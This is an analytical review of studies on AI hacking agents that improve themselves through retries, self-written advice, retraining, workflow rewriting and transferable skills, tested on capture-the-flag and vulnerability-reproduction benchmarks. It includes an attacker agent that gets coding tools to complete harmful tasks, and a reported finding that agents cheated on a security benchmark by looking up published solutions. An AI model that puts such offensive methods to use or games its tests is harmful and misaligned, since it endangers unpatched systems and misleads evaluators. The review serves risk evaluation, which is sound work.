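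The targets were coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI running models from MiniMax, DeepSeek and Qwen. In the setting that Zhang, Liu and colleagues examined most closely, RedEvoAgent succeeded on 93.2% of 280 test cases. Removing the rule for assigning credit lowered its success rate to 87.5%. Removing the separate trials of each tool lowered it to 76.9%, about the same as the 77.5% that the attacker achieved with no guidance document. In this setting, the records of past attacks therefore helped only when combined with direct measurements of what each tool could do.

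The paper also presents RedCodeAgent, which retrieves similar past successes, as an example of memory failing to help. On one DeepSeek target, it scored 37.5 out of 100 for completing harmful tasks, against 67.9 for a single fixed tool and 47.7 for the plain request. It is unclear whether the memories caused the low score. RedEvoAgent scored only 34.3 on the same target without its guidance document, so both attackers may have just chosen their tools badly. With the document, RedEvoAgent scored 74.3, but its gains elsewhere were often much smaller, partly because some targets complied with nearly every request anyway.

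Validation did not always keep out bad lessons. On one MiniMax target, a revision raised the validation score from 18.5 to 28.1, so the program accepted it, but the score on the test requests fell from 28.8 to 20.8. The new guidance focused on using two tools repeatedly, while the earlier version had encouraged the agent to try a wider range. The validation set contained only 20 cases, so a few lucky results could make a worse document score higher.

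## What a small computing budget adds to a hacking agent

Wei and colleagues used capture-the-flag tasks to measure how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with less than $36 of computing. The agent either recovers the flag or doesn't, so scoring doesn't depend on the lenient judges that make jailbreak results hard to interpret. They object to the usual safety test, in which evaluators report the score of one fixed agent. An attacker can change the agent, so that score may understate the risk. They also argue for testing modified agents because US liability law may require developers to consider modifications they could have foreseen.

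### Five kinds of improvement

The study covers five things an attacker can do:

- **More attempts:** run the same agent again from a fresh start.
- **Longer attempts:** let the agent take more actions before the program cuts it off.
- **Revised prompts:** have the model read its latest failed attempt and write advice, which the program adds to the task description for the next try.
- **Self-training:** retrain the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks.
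- **Revised workflows:** have the model rewrite the control code that governs how it works, with scores on practice tasks as a guide.

An agent given more attempts or longer attempts carries nothing from one attempt to the next, because the program clears its memory before each one. Revising the prompt carries experience forward in text, self-training does so in the model's weights, and revising the workflow does so in the scaffold. Revising the prompt comes closest to persistent memory and works much like Reflexion, but the agent uses the resulting advice on only one task.

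Evaluators had mostly ignored methods that let an agent use what it learned in earlier attempts. Of seven earlier evaluations that Wei and colleagues list, five allowed repeated attempts (Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet), but none tried self-training or revising the agent's prompts or workflow.

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, inside an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag tasks. It had no help from people or stronger models, only a check on whether each flag was right. The main benchmark was InterCode CTF, 100 tasks from a competition for high school students. Wei and colleagues dropped ten that the agent could not have solved, for instance because a server no longer existed, and split the rest into 54 practice tasks and 36 test tasks. They also used two harder benchmarks, NYU CTF (200 tasks) and Cybench (40 tasks). The budget for the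 InterCode test was eight GPU-hours, which is eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip or the equivalent spread over several.

### How much of the gain came from learning

The unmodified agent solved 58% of the test tasks in one attempt. The best use of the budget raised the success rate to just over 81%, a gain of about 23 percentage points, or more than 40% in relative terms.

Wei and colleagues single out revised prompts as the most dangerous of the five methods. The paper's counts of failed tasks let us compare revised prompts with the same number of plain retries. The table gives the percentage of the 36 test tasks solved within each number of attempts.

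| Attempts per task | Plain retries | Revised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.1 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 68.0 | 68.9 |
| 3 | 71.8 | 73.6 |
| 5 | 75.4 | 77.8 |
| 10 | 80.6 | 81.4 |

After ten attempts, the agent that wrote itself advice led plain retrying by about a third of one task. Plain retrying had by then raised success by 39% relative to its starting point, so nearly all of the headline improvement requires no learning. The advice may have helped a little at intermediate numbers of attempts, where the lead reached almost one task.

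Wei and colleagues make the advantage look larger by comparing the percentage drop in failures, which was 58.6% with revised prompts and 53.6% with retries. But the revised-prompt runs happened to start with about one more failure, before the model had revised anything. Failures caused by bad luck are the easiest to fix on a second try, so a worse start exaggerates the later improvement. Wei and colleagues also credit revised prompts with teaching the agent to format its output properly, since formatting failures fell from 2.9 tasks to 0.2, but plain retries reduced them about as much, from 2.4 to 0.1.

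Revised prompts also use more compute per attempt, so eight GPU-hours allow up to 33 plain attempts at each task but at most 15 with revised prompts.

### Improving a single attempt

Longer attempts, self-training and revised workflows can all raise the chance of success on a single try, which retrying cannot do. These results also come from the paper's failure counts for the 36 test tasks.

| Version of the agent | Success in one attempt (%) |
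|---|---|
| Unmodified, up to 10 rounds of action | 48.1 |
| Unmodified, up to 20 rounds (the default) | 55.0 |
| Unmodified, up to 30 rounds | 58.1 |
| Self-trained, 5 passes over the data | 53.3 |
| Self-trained, 10 passes over the data | 53.9 |
| Workflow after 2 revisions | 63.3 |
| Workflow after 9 revisions | 62.8 |

Extra rounds stopped helping at 40. In one failed run, the agent gave the same output from the fifth round until the program cut it off at the sixtieth. Long runs also filled the model's context window, and the agent broke its scaffold's required format more often.

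Self-training used 33 successful attempts from the practice tasks and took 7.1 GPU-hours, nearly the whole budget. Wei and colleagues report that the model trained for five passes consistently beat the original on the test tasks, but the failure counts show no gain when the model gets only one attempt. Training for ten passes made the model's attempts more alike and doubled the number of runs in which it got stuck repeating itself. This hurts an attacker who also plans to retry, since retrying works only if the attempts differ.

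Revising the workflow gave the clearest improvement, and it came early. Two revisions took about 5.5 GPU-hours, including the final test. Nine would take about 20, far over the budget, and gave no better result. Formatting failures disappeared, which suggests that much of the gain came from repairing a clumsy scaffold rather than discovering anything about hacking. The gain would have been smaller with a better initial scaffold.

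All these differences are uncertain because results vary between runs. Two sets of runs of the same unmodified agent gave 55.0% and 58.1%, so the gain from revised workflows is between five and eight points, depending on which set is the baseline, and the self-training results could easily be chance. The paper's 95% confidence intervals cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks, but with just 36 tasks, the choice of tasks matters too. If the agent solves 81% of them, a standard interval that accounts for the choice of tasks runs from about 66% to 91%. The improvement over the baseline is more certain than the success rate itself, because both rates come from the same tasks.

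The agent failed nearly every task on the harder benchmarks. Raising the limit from 10 rounds to 30 increased its single-attempt success rate from 2.6% to 3.4% on NYU CTF and from 5.0% to 6.3% on Cybench. Wei and colleagues tested revised prompts, self-training and revised workflows only on InterCode, so the 40% figure applies just to that benchmark's tasks, which were written for teenagers.

### Why each extra attempt adds less

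To describe the effect of retrying, Wei and colleagues use a formula from earlier research on repeated sampling:

success ≈ exp(a·k^(−b)),

where k is the number of attempts, a is negative and b is positive. (The paper prints b as negative, but success would then fall as attempts increased.) The value of a fixes the success rate on the first attempt, and b determines how quickly further attempts help.

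The illustrative values a = −0.55 and b = 0.4, which are not from the paper, give a curve close to the plain-retry results above.

| Attempts per task | Illustrative success (%) | Extra attempts per added point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.7 | – |
| 10 | 80.3 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 91.7 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 96.6 | about 180 |

In its first few attempts, the agent solves the tasks it can usually solve. Later attempts go to the remaining tasks, on which its chance of success is small or zero. The formula implies that the success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase, which can't be right if some tasks are beyond the model. It is therefore safer to use the formula to summarise the attempts made than to forecast the results of thousands more. *CyberEvolver* (2026) attributes the levelling off to every attempt following the same rules for planning and using tools.

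The InterCode results show little sign of an agent learning from its failures. Learning would raise its chance of solving the remaining tasks, so its success rate should level off less than it does with plain retries. But the curve for revised prompts flattens too, and its lead over plain retries shrinks from 2.4 points at five attempts to 0.8 at ten.

### Targets that remember earlier attempts

Retrying and revising prompts both require that the agent can reset the target or attack an identical copy. Wei and colleagues call targets that allow this "non-stateful" and targets that keep the effects of earlier actions "stateful".

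An attacker that gets only one proper attempt at a stateful target can't use against that target what it learns from failing. A mistake early in the attempt can also close off routes that would have worked. The attacker can only practice elsewhere, and to make that practice realistic, it must first gather enough information to build an imitation of the target. It may then learn false lessons wherever the imitation differs from the real system.

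For these targets, the study counts only single-attempt success, so the large gain from retrying disappears, and the best result in the failure counts is the 63.3% from revised workflows. Even that figure may be too high, because all the tasks were ordinary exercises that the experimenters could reset, and none of them locked an account or raised an alarm. The practice tasks also came from the same competition as the test tasks, so the agent practised on tasks unusually similar to the test tasks.

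The study's division of targets into two kinds is also too simple. A real system might tolerate several failed attempts before reacting, or notice only some kinds of action, and the value of learning would then fall between the study's two cases.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites the 40% result as evidence that static tests understate risk, and reports later experiments in which AI defenders were added to practice networks. The defenders hardened machines and responded to intrusions during the attack. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag with no defender and none against the best defensive arrangement. On a simulated company network, a defender reduced the number of machines the attacker took over by 45% and slowed it by a factor of three. A smaller defending model on the same network detected the attacker sooner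 but still lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. The experiments did not test whether an attacker could return with notes and do better.

### What has changed since 2025

The study's agent is very weak by current standards. It solved 6% or 7% of Cybench in one attempt, whereas Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite 93% for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow hacking exercises, even with a modest budget. A model that already solves 93% of a benchmark cannot improve by 40% on it, so the study's headline percentage doesn't apply to current models. Measuring what they gain from extra computing requires harder tasks.

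Newer evidence suggests that longer attempts help more than the 2025 study found. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Attempts at the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Part of the difference from the 2025 result is probably due to the scaffold, because AISI's agents could condense their earlier history when it grew too long. But newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold, so the models matter as well.

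The returns still diminish. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size takes twice as much compute as the last. But models now keep improving up to much larger budgets than before. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and found that all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

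Wei and colleagues asked evaluators to keep raising the number and length of attempts until scores stopped improving, and to show that they had. AISI has adopted much of this. It now tests models at several budgets and is working on ways to identify the smallest budget that gives an informative result, according to its *More compute, more capability* (2026). Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the length of hacking tasks that the most capable models could complete 80% of the time, from tasks that take a skilled person roughly 2 hours to ones that take 14.

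AISI has not adopted the part of the proposal about learning across episodes. McFadyen and colleagues' methods (larger budgets, condensed history and repeated submissions) all work within a single episode. An agent could learn from a rejected flag and try something else, but it carried nothing into its next episode. Their results strengthen the case that fixed-budget tests understate what an attacker can do, but they don't show how much memory across episodes would add.

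Some evidence also suggests that agents are poor at learning from their failures. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, observed that agents on Cybench typically succeeded on the first try or not at all, and failed to find and fix their errors or change approach. This is more consistent with the small benefit from revised prompts in the 2025 study than with AISI's late successes. Both this finding and AISI's could be right if recovering from a mistake takes a newer model or a much larger computing budget than most tests allow.

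Extra spending may also help attackers more than defenders. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench rose steadily with the money spent. But when the strongest models did a defensive task, searching security logs for signs of an intrusion, they came close to their best results within about 20 tool calls. The two tasks are quite different, though, and a harder investigation might also benefit from a larger budget.

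## A hacking agent that revises itself after each failure

Wei and colleagues' agent wrote itself advice after each failed attempt but did barely better than plain retrying. CyberEvolver, a system that researchers at Fudan University released in May 2026, changes far more of the agent between attempts. Within 16 attempts, it solved many targets that the unchanged agent had failed to solve in 16. It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from learning, because self-revision also gives the agent more time on each target and more variety in its attempts.

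### Attempt, diagnose, revise, select

The agent starts with a deliberately simple scaffold and works on a target for up to 30 steps. If it fails, a model summarizes the attempt, diagnoses what went wrong and scores how far the agent got. The program then produces several revised versions of the agent without changing the model's weights. A revision can change the agent's general approach, its instructions for working in the environment, how it receives the results of its actions, and the skills it can load. Each version starts over on the same target. The program revises the most promising versions again, and stops when one succeeds or the attempts run out.

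The progress score only helps to choose between versions. A separate checker determines whether an attempt has succeeded, so a wrong diagnosis can waste attempts but can't make a failed attempt count as a success.

### Sixteen attempts without revision

As the main control, the researchers ran the unchanged agent 16 times on each target and counted the target as solved if any run succeeded. They used four open-weight models: DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3-235B. The tasks were 192 NYU CTF challenges, 33 AutoPenBench exercises in breaking into practice machines, and 40 real web application vulnerabilities from CVE-Bench. The agents attempted the CVE-Bench tasks both with and without a description of the flaw. The table gives the percentage of targets solved, averaged over the four models, as reported on the *CyberEvolver* project page.

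| Tasks | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | Self-revision, up to 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF | 19.3 | 24.9 | 25.7 | 38.1 |
| AutoPenBench | 32.4 | 43.7 | 44.7 | 65.9 |
| CVE-Bench, flaw not described | 14.9 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 30.6 |
| CVE-Bench, flaw described | 18.9 | 27.0 | 30.6 | 37.5 |
| Average | 21.4 | 28.0 | 29.5 | 43.0 |

Before rounding, giving the unchanged agent 16 attempts instead of 4 added 1.4 points on average, and the self-revising agent scored 13.6 points above the 16-attempt result. The unchanged agent solved some targets within a few tries and almost never solved the rest, so it probably would not have matched the self-revising agent even with more retries.

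Self-revision solved more targets than retrying in all 16 combinations of model and task set, with a median gain of about 10 points. The largest gain was 39.3 points, for Qwen3 on AutoPenBench, where self-revision solved 21 of the 33 targets and retrying solved 8. The smallest was 5 points, or two targets out of 40, for both DeepSeek and Qwen3 on CVE-Bench when the agent was given a description of the flaw. Averaged over the task sets, the gain ranged from 9.8 points for DeepSeek to 17.7 for Qwen3. The NYU CTF results are the most reliable because that set is by far the largest, and self-revision solved between 17 and 29 more targets per model there.

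### The comparison with ACE

The researchers also compared CyberEvolver with ACE, a method that keeps its lessons in a written playbook. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE's three separate steps, which are attempting a task, drawing lessons from it, and adding those lessons to the playbook as short entries. Each entry includes a count of how often it helped or misled the agent. ACE changes individual entries because rewriting a whole document can destroy its contents. In one test of an earlier method, a rewrite cut the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes. ACE improved results by an average of 10.6% on tasks involving everyday software and 8.6% on financial analysis.

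ACE did much worse at hacking. With one playbook shared across each task set, it scored anywhere from 15.1 points below the 16-attempt control to 12.1 points above it. It did worse than the control in 10 of the 16 combinations, tied in three and did better in three.

However, ACE and plain retrying may not have had equal budgets. The main results table in *CyberEvolver* presents them as matched at 16 attempts, but the experiment's description gives ACE four attempts per target, and an appendix describes a single pass through the tasks. On average, ACE scored about three points lower than the unchanged agent did with 16 attempts and two points lower than it did with four, but nearly five points higher than it did with one. If ACE had only one attempt per target, it beat the unchanged agent in 14 of the 16 combinations. These results therefore can't show that a shared playbook is worse than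 retrying.

A second test does match the number of attempts. The researchers gave ACE a separate playbook for each target and let it try 16 times. The total across all models and task sets was 1,220 targets, counting each target once per model and the CVE-Bench targets twice. According to the paper's resource tables, plain retrying solved 332, ACE solved 399 and CyberEvolver solved 483, although the main table lists five more for CyberEvolver. Written lessons about a single target therefore achieved a little under half of CyberEvolver's gain over plain retrying, with about 23% fewer tokens than CyberEvolver used. Nearly all of ACE's gain came from NYU CTF, though, and some of it may reflect differences between ACE's basic scaffold and the unchanged agent's.

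### Equal attempts against equal cost

Besides making the attempts, CyberEvolver has to call a model after each failure to summarise and diagnose what happened, then four more times for each revised version.

Even so, the researchers report that CyberEvolver used 17.5% fewer tokens on average than 16 retries, because it succeeded on more targets and stopped after each success. The published totals imply a reduction of about 29% on AutoPenBench but only 6% on NYU CTF, which contains most of the targets.

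The totals may also leave out some of the cost. The paper describes them as sums over the 16 attempts and doesn't make clear whether they include the calls for diagnosis and revision. If they don't, the saving disappears once those calls cost more than about 21% as much as the attempts. The paper also describes the control as stopping at its first success, but the researchers would have needed all 16 runs on each target to estimate the success rates for one and four attempts. If the control's total includes runs made after a success, it overstates the cost of retrying.

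Measurements from ordinary software tasks suggest that the missing calls could matter. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) counted every token that several self-improving agents used. For two methods that rewrite an agent's scaffold, its figures imply that analysing past attempts and writing revisions took roughly 12% and 46% as many tokens as doing the tasks. Testing the revisions took far more. For these two methods and a third that writes skills, self-improvement used more tokens in total than the tasks themselves. An agent that kept a short note about its failures was at least as accurate as all three, and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. CyberEvolver avoids most of the extra token use from testing because each test of a revised version is also another attempt at the target.

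Reflection can even do worse than retrying. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested small models on mathematics problems and compared seven methods with repeated sampling that used the same number of tokens. None of the methods was reliably better in any of 36 comparisons. Ten comparisons were reliably worse, all for methods in which the model inspected its own work. But those models never learned whether their answers were right, whereas a hacking agent in an exercise learns whether each attempt worked, so it can keep any success and revise only after real failures.

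Higher token use is unlikely to explain CyberEvolver's advantage over retrying. Going from 4 to 16 retries added only 1.4 points, so even if self-revision actually used twice as many tokens as the control, another 16 retries would probably add little. Using those tokens differently might add more.

### Would longer attempts do as well?

Each attempt could last at most 30 steps. If an unchanged agent needs 50 steps to hack a target, it will fail however many times it retries. McFadyen and colleagues warn that an apparent plateau may come from limits on turns or time rather than from the model. CyberEvolver's attempts averaged 22 to 29 steps, depending on the model and task set, so many probably reached the limit.

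Self-revision partly gets around this limit. The diagnosis can pass on what the agent finds in its first 30 steps to the next version. By the fourth round, a version can benefit from 90 steps of earlier work on the same target. The unchanged agent starts each attempt with no information about the target. A fairer control would therefore also give the unchanged agent fewer, longer attempts with the same total number of steps or tokens.

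A larger token budget could make a large difference, at least for the strongest models. AISI's practice network "The Last Ones" would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. No model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens, whereas CyberEvolver's individual attempts averaged under one million. But two of CyberEvolver's four models date from before November 2025, and AISI saw smaller gains from extra tokens in models that old.

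However, *CTFExplorer* (2026), a study of agents attacking several websites at once, found that one agent's success rate stayed between 55.0% and 62.5% despite large changes in its budget and in the number of helper agents it could use. Agents that got stuck tended to spend more without reconsidering their earlier assumptions. If that is the usual problem, diagnosing a failure and starting again could work better than continuing.

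### Learning from failure or trying different agents

The control repeats one agent 16 times, whereas CyberEvolver tries up to 16 different ones. Some of its gain could come from this variety, even if the diagnoses were worthless. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found a similar effect in systems that improve programs over many rounds. With a budget of $20 for each of nine mathematical problems, generating many programs and keeping the best one matched or beat an elaborate system on four problems. A method that built on randomly chosen earlier programs did so on six.

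To test whether the gains come from learning from failures or just from trying varied agents, researchers could produce 16 different agents without showing the revising model anything about the failed attempts. CyberEvolver's ablations come closest to this test. They used the 40 CVE-Bench targets without descriptions, apparently with Kimi K2.5. With that model, retrying solved 20.0% of the targets and the full system solved 37.5%. The system solved 32.5% with a plain summary in place of the structured diagnosis, 30.0% with a single line of revisions instead of several competing versions, and 27.5% when it revised the whole scaffold at once rather than part by part.

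These differences are two, three and four targets, so they are weak evidence of which component matters most. All three reduced versions still did better than retrying, but they also used information from the failed attempts, so variety could explain some of their advantage.

The researchers' main example looks more like learning. The agent attempted a web challenge that only 4.1% of 1,096 human teams solved in competition. The original version spent its whole attempt on an approach that didn't work. After three rounds of revision, the agent abandoned that approach, investigated the target more carefully and solved the challenge in 18 steps. But the researchers chose this single case to illustrate their system, so it can't show how often revision works this way.

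### Public tasks and remembered solutions

The NYU CTF challenges come from competitions between 2017 and 2023, and many such challenges have published solutions. To avoid this problem, Lee, Bae and Yun tested agents on live competitions in *CTFusion* (2026). According to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), their agents solved 14.4% of the NYU CTF tasks but only 6.3% of the live ones. The live challenges may also have been harder, so recall of published solutions may not explain the whole difference. Giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of its flags came from public solutions.

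CyberEvolver's agents couldn't search the web, but the models' training data may have included solutions to the challenges. Memorized solutions would also raise the control's score, since it used the same models. They could still widen the gap between CyberEvolver and the control, because the model that diagnoses failures receives information about the challenge. If it recalls a published solution, it can write the method into the next version of the agent.

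The researchers checked successful runs for flags that agents had submitted without doing the work, and found that the agents had generally inspected the target, run tools and adjusted their approach before submitting. This check would catch an agent that remembered the flag, but could easily miss one that remembered how to solve the challenge. Running both the control and the self-revising agent on new challenges would be a better test.

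A more capable model may also matter more than self-revision. CyberEvolver's best result on CVE-Bench without descriptions was 37.5%. *CyberEvolver* cites OpenAI's 90% result for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, on 34 tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark. That version had scoring flaws that could inflate results, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is very large. Gains measured on much weaker models may not apply to current ones, as with Wei and colleagues' results.

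### Improvement on one target at a time

CyberEvolver starts with the same simple agent on every new target. It carries over nothing it learned from earlier targets, so an attacker has to pay for the whole process again each time. The method also needs a target that tolerates repeated failures, or a copy that the attacker can reset.

The researchers did not test whether a revised agent does better on other targets, but they tried HGM, a software engineering method that looks for one improved agent to use on every task. With Kimi K2.5, they gave HGM 640 attempts across the 40 CVE-Bench targets without descriptions, an average of 16 per target. All of its versions together solved 10 targets, compared with 8 for plain retrying and 15 for CyberEvolver. Most of HGM's revisions added tools that repeated what the agent could already do, so its small gain may be due more to poor revisions than to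 a limit on what carries over between targets.

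## Security skills learned on some tasks and reused on others

CyberEvolver improves an agent for one target and then starts again on the next. In *SELFOP*, Ullah, Kaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could learn from one set of security tasks and do better on others. Their system, SelfOp, rewrites a skill but leaves the model and its control code unchanged. Two OpenAI models improved by 17 and 18.5 percentage points. The agent got only one attempt at each test task, so retrying can't explain the improvement.

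### Reproducing a known flaw

The tasks come from *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,507 real software flaws from 188 open-source projects. Google's automated testing service had found these flaws, and developers had already fixed them. The agent receives a short description of the flaw, the source code from before the fix and a working copy of the program, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. A checker then scores the attempt without relying on a model's judgement. It runs the input on the program from before and after the fix, and the attempt succeeds only if the old version crashes and the fixed one doesn't.

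The programs have a median length of about 387,000 lines of code. In 2025, the best combination of agent and model that Wang and colleagues tested succeeded on 22% of a 300-task sample.

Defenders reproduce flaws to confirm that a report is real and that a fix works. While testing agents, Wang and colleagues found 18 incomplete fixes and, with an additional search of current software, 34 previously unknown flaws. Attackers can use the ability to reproduce flaws against people who haven't yet installed a fix.

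### Turning failures into general instructions

SelfOp starts with the benchmark's short instructions. The agent attempts a batch of practice tasks, and the same model then reviews each attempt. It first identifies which part of the check the attempt failed, then what the agent did to cause that, then how the instructions contributed. The model judges the agent's behaviour before it sees the instructions, so that they don't bias its diagnosis. It can also see background information about each practice flaw, including the official fix.

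A lesson from one failure may apply to only one program, so SelfOp keeps only lessons that recur across several tasks. It reviews successes as well as failures, which makes it less likely to remove advice that already works. SelfOp adds lessons the skill doesn't cover, and makes existing advice clearer or more prominent if the agent isn't following it. Learning stops when the reviews produce few lessons that aren't already in the skill.

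Ullah and colleagues compare this process to training a neural network, where a program traces errors back through the network to decide how to adjust its weights. Here the system adjusts written text instead. The finished skill is mostly general working procedure, with little about particular flaws.

### Results and the exchange of skills

With GPT-5.4-mini, the smaller model, SelfOp selected the version of the skill it had after 128 practice tasks. Ullah and colleagues tested the agent on 80 other tasks, then swapped the two models' skills. The table gives the percentage of test tasks each model solved.

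| Instructions | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own instructions | 38 | 49 |
| Skill written by GPT-5.4-mini | 55 | 62 |
| Skill written by GPT-5.4 | 65 | 67.5 |

With its own skill, each model solved 14 or 15 more of the 80 tasks, which is unlikely to be chance. The size of the gain is less certain, because a 95% confidence interval for the smaller model's 55% success rate runs from about 44% to 65%. With its skill, the smaller model also solved five more tasks than the larger one did without a skill, though a lead that small could easily be luck. The smaller model's price per token is 30% of the larger one's, according to OpenAI's pages for *GPT-5.4* and *GPT-5.4 mini*.

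When the models exchanged skills, the smaller model did ten points better with the larger model's skill than with its own. It came within two tasks of the larger model using the same skill, narrowing the gap between them from 11 points to 2.5. Much of the larger model's original lead may therefore have come from a better way of working that can be passed on in writing. The ten-point difference between the two skills is only eight tasks, though, so the evidence that the larger model wrote the better skill is weaker than the evidence that both skills helped.

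If this result holds more widely, one group could pay for the learning and many others could reuse it. A developer can restrict access to its strongest model, but it would have much less control over a skill the model wrote, because a skill is a set of text files. Defenders would benefit too, since a security team could develop a skill with an expensive model and use it for routine checks with a cheap one.

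ASTRA's strategy library also helped a smaller model, but that model may have had notes about the requests it was tested on. SelfOp's exchange is better evidence because the test tasks were not among the practice tasks. However, both of its models came from OpenAI and ran in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, so the experiment doesn't show whether a skill would work as well with another company's model or in a different scaffold.

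### Which parts of SelfOp helped

Ullah and colleagues built up the system in stages, using GPT-5.4-mini throughout. For every row of the table except the last, they chose the final version of each skill by its score on 40 separate validation tasks. For the last row, they used SelfOp's own stopping rule.

| Method | Success on test tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| Benchmark's own instructions | 38 |
| Review all attempts together | 41 |
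| Review each attempt separately | 39 |
| Trace each attempt back in stages | 48 |
| Also keep only recurring lessons | 48 |
| Also check what the skill already covers | 51 |
| Also use SelfOp's stopping rule | 55 |

Tracing attempts back in stages made the largest difference. Keeping only recurring lessons did not raise the test score, but it let the agent reach the same validation score after 96 practice tasks instead of 128. Requiring lessons to recur more often lowered the test score to 42% or 35%, depending on how strict the requirement was. Reviewing larger batches also lowered it to 35%, slightly below the score with the original instructions, so the method can fail to help if its settings are wrong.

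Most of the differences between stages are small. One finished skill's score varied by two to three points across three tests. Ullah and colleagues say that every difference they base their conclusions on is larger than this, but the three-point gain from checking what the skill already covers is not clearly larger. The repeated tests also don't measure how much the skill would vary if SelfOp learned from different practice tasks.

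The stopping rule's advantage is three tasks. SelfOp can apply the rule without validation tasks, but the researchers calibrated the rule on ten earlier runs that used them. They also scored the test tasks throughout development, so they may have favoured design choices that suited those 80 tasks. Testing on new tasks would show whether the 55% result generalises.

About half of the improvement came from the background information about practice flaws. Without it, SelfOp used only whether each attempt had worked, and raised the smaller model's success rate from 36% to 45%. (The 36% is a slightly different figure for the same starting point.) Such background information is often available for flaws that developers have already fixed, but an agent practising on undiscovered flaws would not have it.

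### Comparisons with other methods and cost

The paper also uses the two simpler review methods in the table to compare SelfOp with rival systems. Reviewing all attempts together resembles MCE, another skill-rewriting method, and reviewing them separately resembles ACE, the playbook method that CyberEvolver's developers also tested. Ullah and colleagues built both versions themselves and gave them the same background information as SelfOp. They report that unmodified MCE and ACE learned too much from the single reference answer for each task.

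SelfOp's 55% is 14 points above the MCE-like version and 16 above the ACE-like one. But SelfOp had the benefit of its own stopping rule, while the researchers chose the other two methods' final skills by validation score. When they chose SelfOp's skill the same way, its lead was 10 to 12 points. That is still sizeable, though ACE's and MCE's own developers might have adapted their methods to these tasks more successfully.

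Most of the cost comes from running the agent. Scoring the 80 test tasks after every revision cost $1,400, or about $1.25 per attempt. At that rate, 128 practice attempts would cost about $160, plus the cost of review. Unlike CyberEvolver, SelfOp can spread the cost of learning over every later task. Longer instructions might still make each attempt more expensive. The main comparison gives agents the same time limit but does not equalize their computation.

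### A low starting point

The skills improved agents that were performing well below their models' best. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 79.0% on CyberGym at its highest reasoning effort, 30 points above its starting score in the SelfOp study and 11.5 points above its score with the skill. The two tests may have used different tasks and time limits, so they aren't directly comparable. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the skill may partly have taught the agent to do what it would have done anyway with more time to reason. Running GPT-5.4 at its highest effort with and without the skill would test this.

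The original instructions were also very basic. Some of what the agent learned was about how the benchmark supplies its files and checks answers, which a person could have explained in advance. As with the formatting errors in Wei and colleagues' study, part of the gain may come from fixing a poor initial setup. Comparing SelfOp's skill with one written by an experienced security researcher would better show how much the automated learning adds.

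### Overlap between practice and test tasks

Ullah and colleagues divided the tasks at random, so practice and test tasks could come from the same project. This overlap was probably common, because the ten largest projects supply about 38% of CyberGym's tasks, an average of 57 each. A project with 57 tasks would have about a 99% chance of appearing among 128 randomly chosen practice tasks. An agent could therefore benefit from having learned how a particular program handles its input, even if it had never seen the flaw in the test task.

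This probably explains only a small part of the gain. Wang and colleagues removed flaws that shared a fix, and similar programs that crashed in nearly the same way, so CyberGym should have far fewer near-copies than AdvBench. SelfOp also discards lessons that come from only one or two tasks, which should remove most details about individual projects. Keeping all of a project's flaws on the same side of the split would test how well the skill works on unfamiliar software.

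Even that test would cover only one kind of work. Every task is to produce an input that crashes a program, and nearly all the programs are written in C or C++, where memory-handling mistakes are common. Ullah and colleagues suggest the same method could work for finding or fixing flaws, but they did not test either.

### Flaws the models may already know

All the software flaws in CyberGym became public between January 2017 and April 2025. OpenAI lists a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025 for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, so their training data could have included descriptions of the flaws as well as the fixes.

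Wang and colleagues checked for this problem in four older models by comparing each model's success rate on flaws disclosed before and after its cutoff. They found no statistically significant difference, but they had only 88 to 142 later flaws per model, too few to rule out a modest effect. GPT-4.1, for example, succeeded on 9.7% of the earlier flaws and 5.6% of the later ones. The same check is impossible for GPT-5.4 because CyberGym contains no flaws disclosed after that model's cutoff.

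As with CyberEvolver, memorised information would also raise the baseline, but it could still inflate the gain if the skill helped the model use what it remembered. Agents may also find answers during a test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that 37.1% of passes on another security benchmark involved cheating, including searching online for published solutions.

### From a crash to an attack

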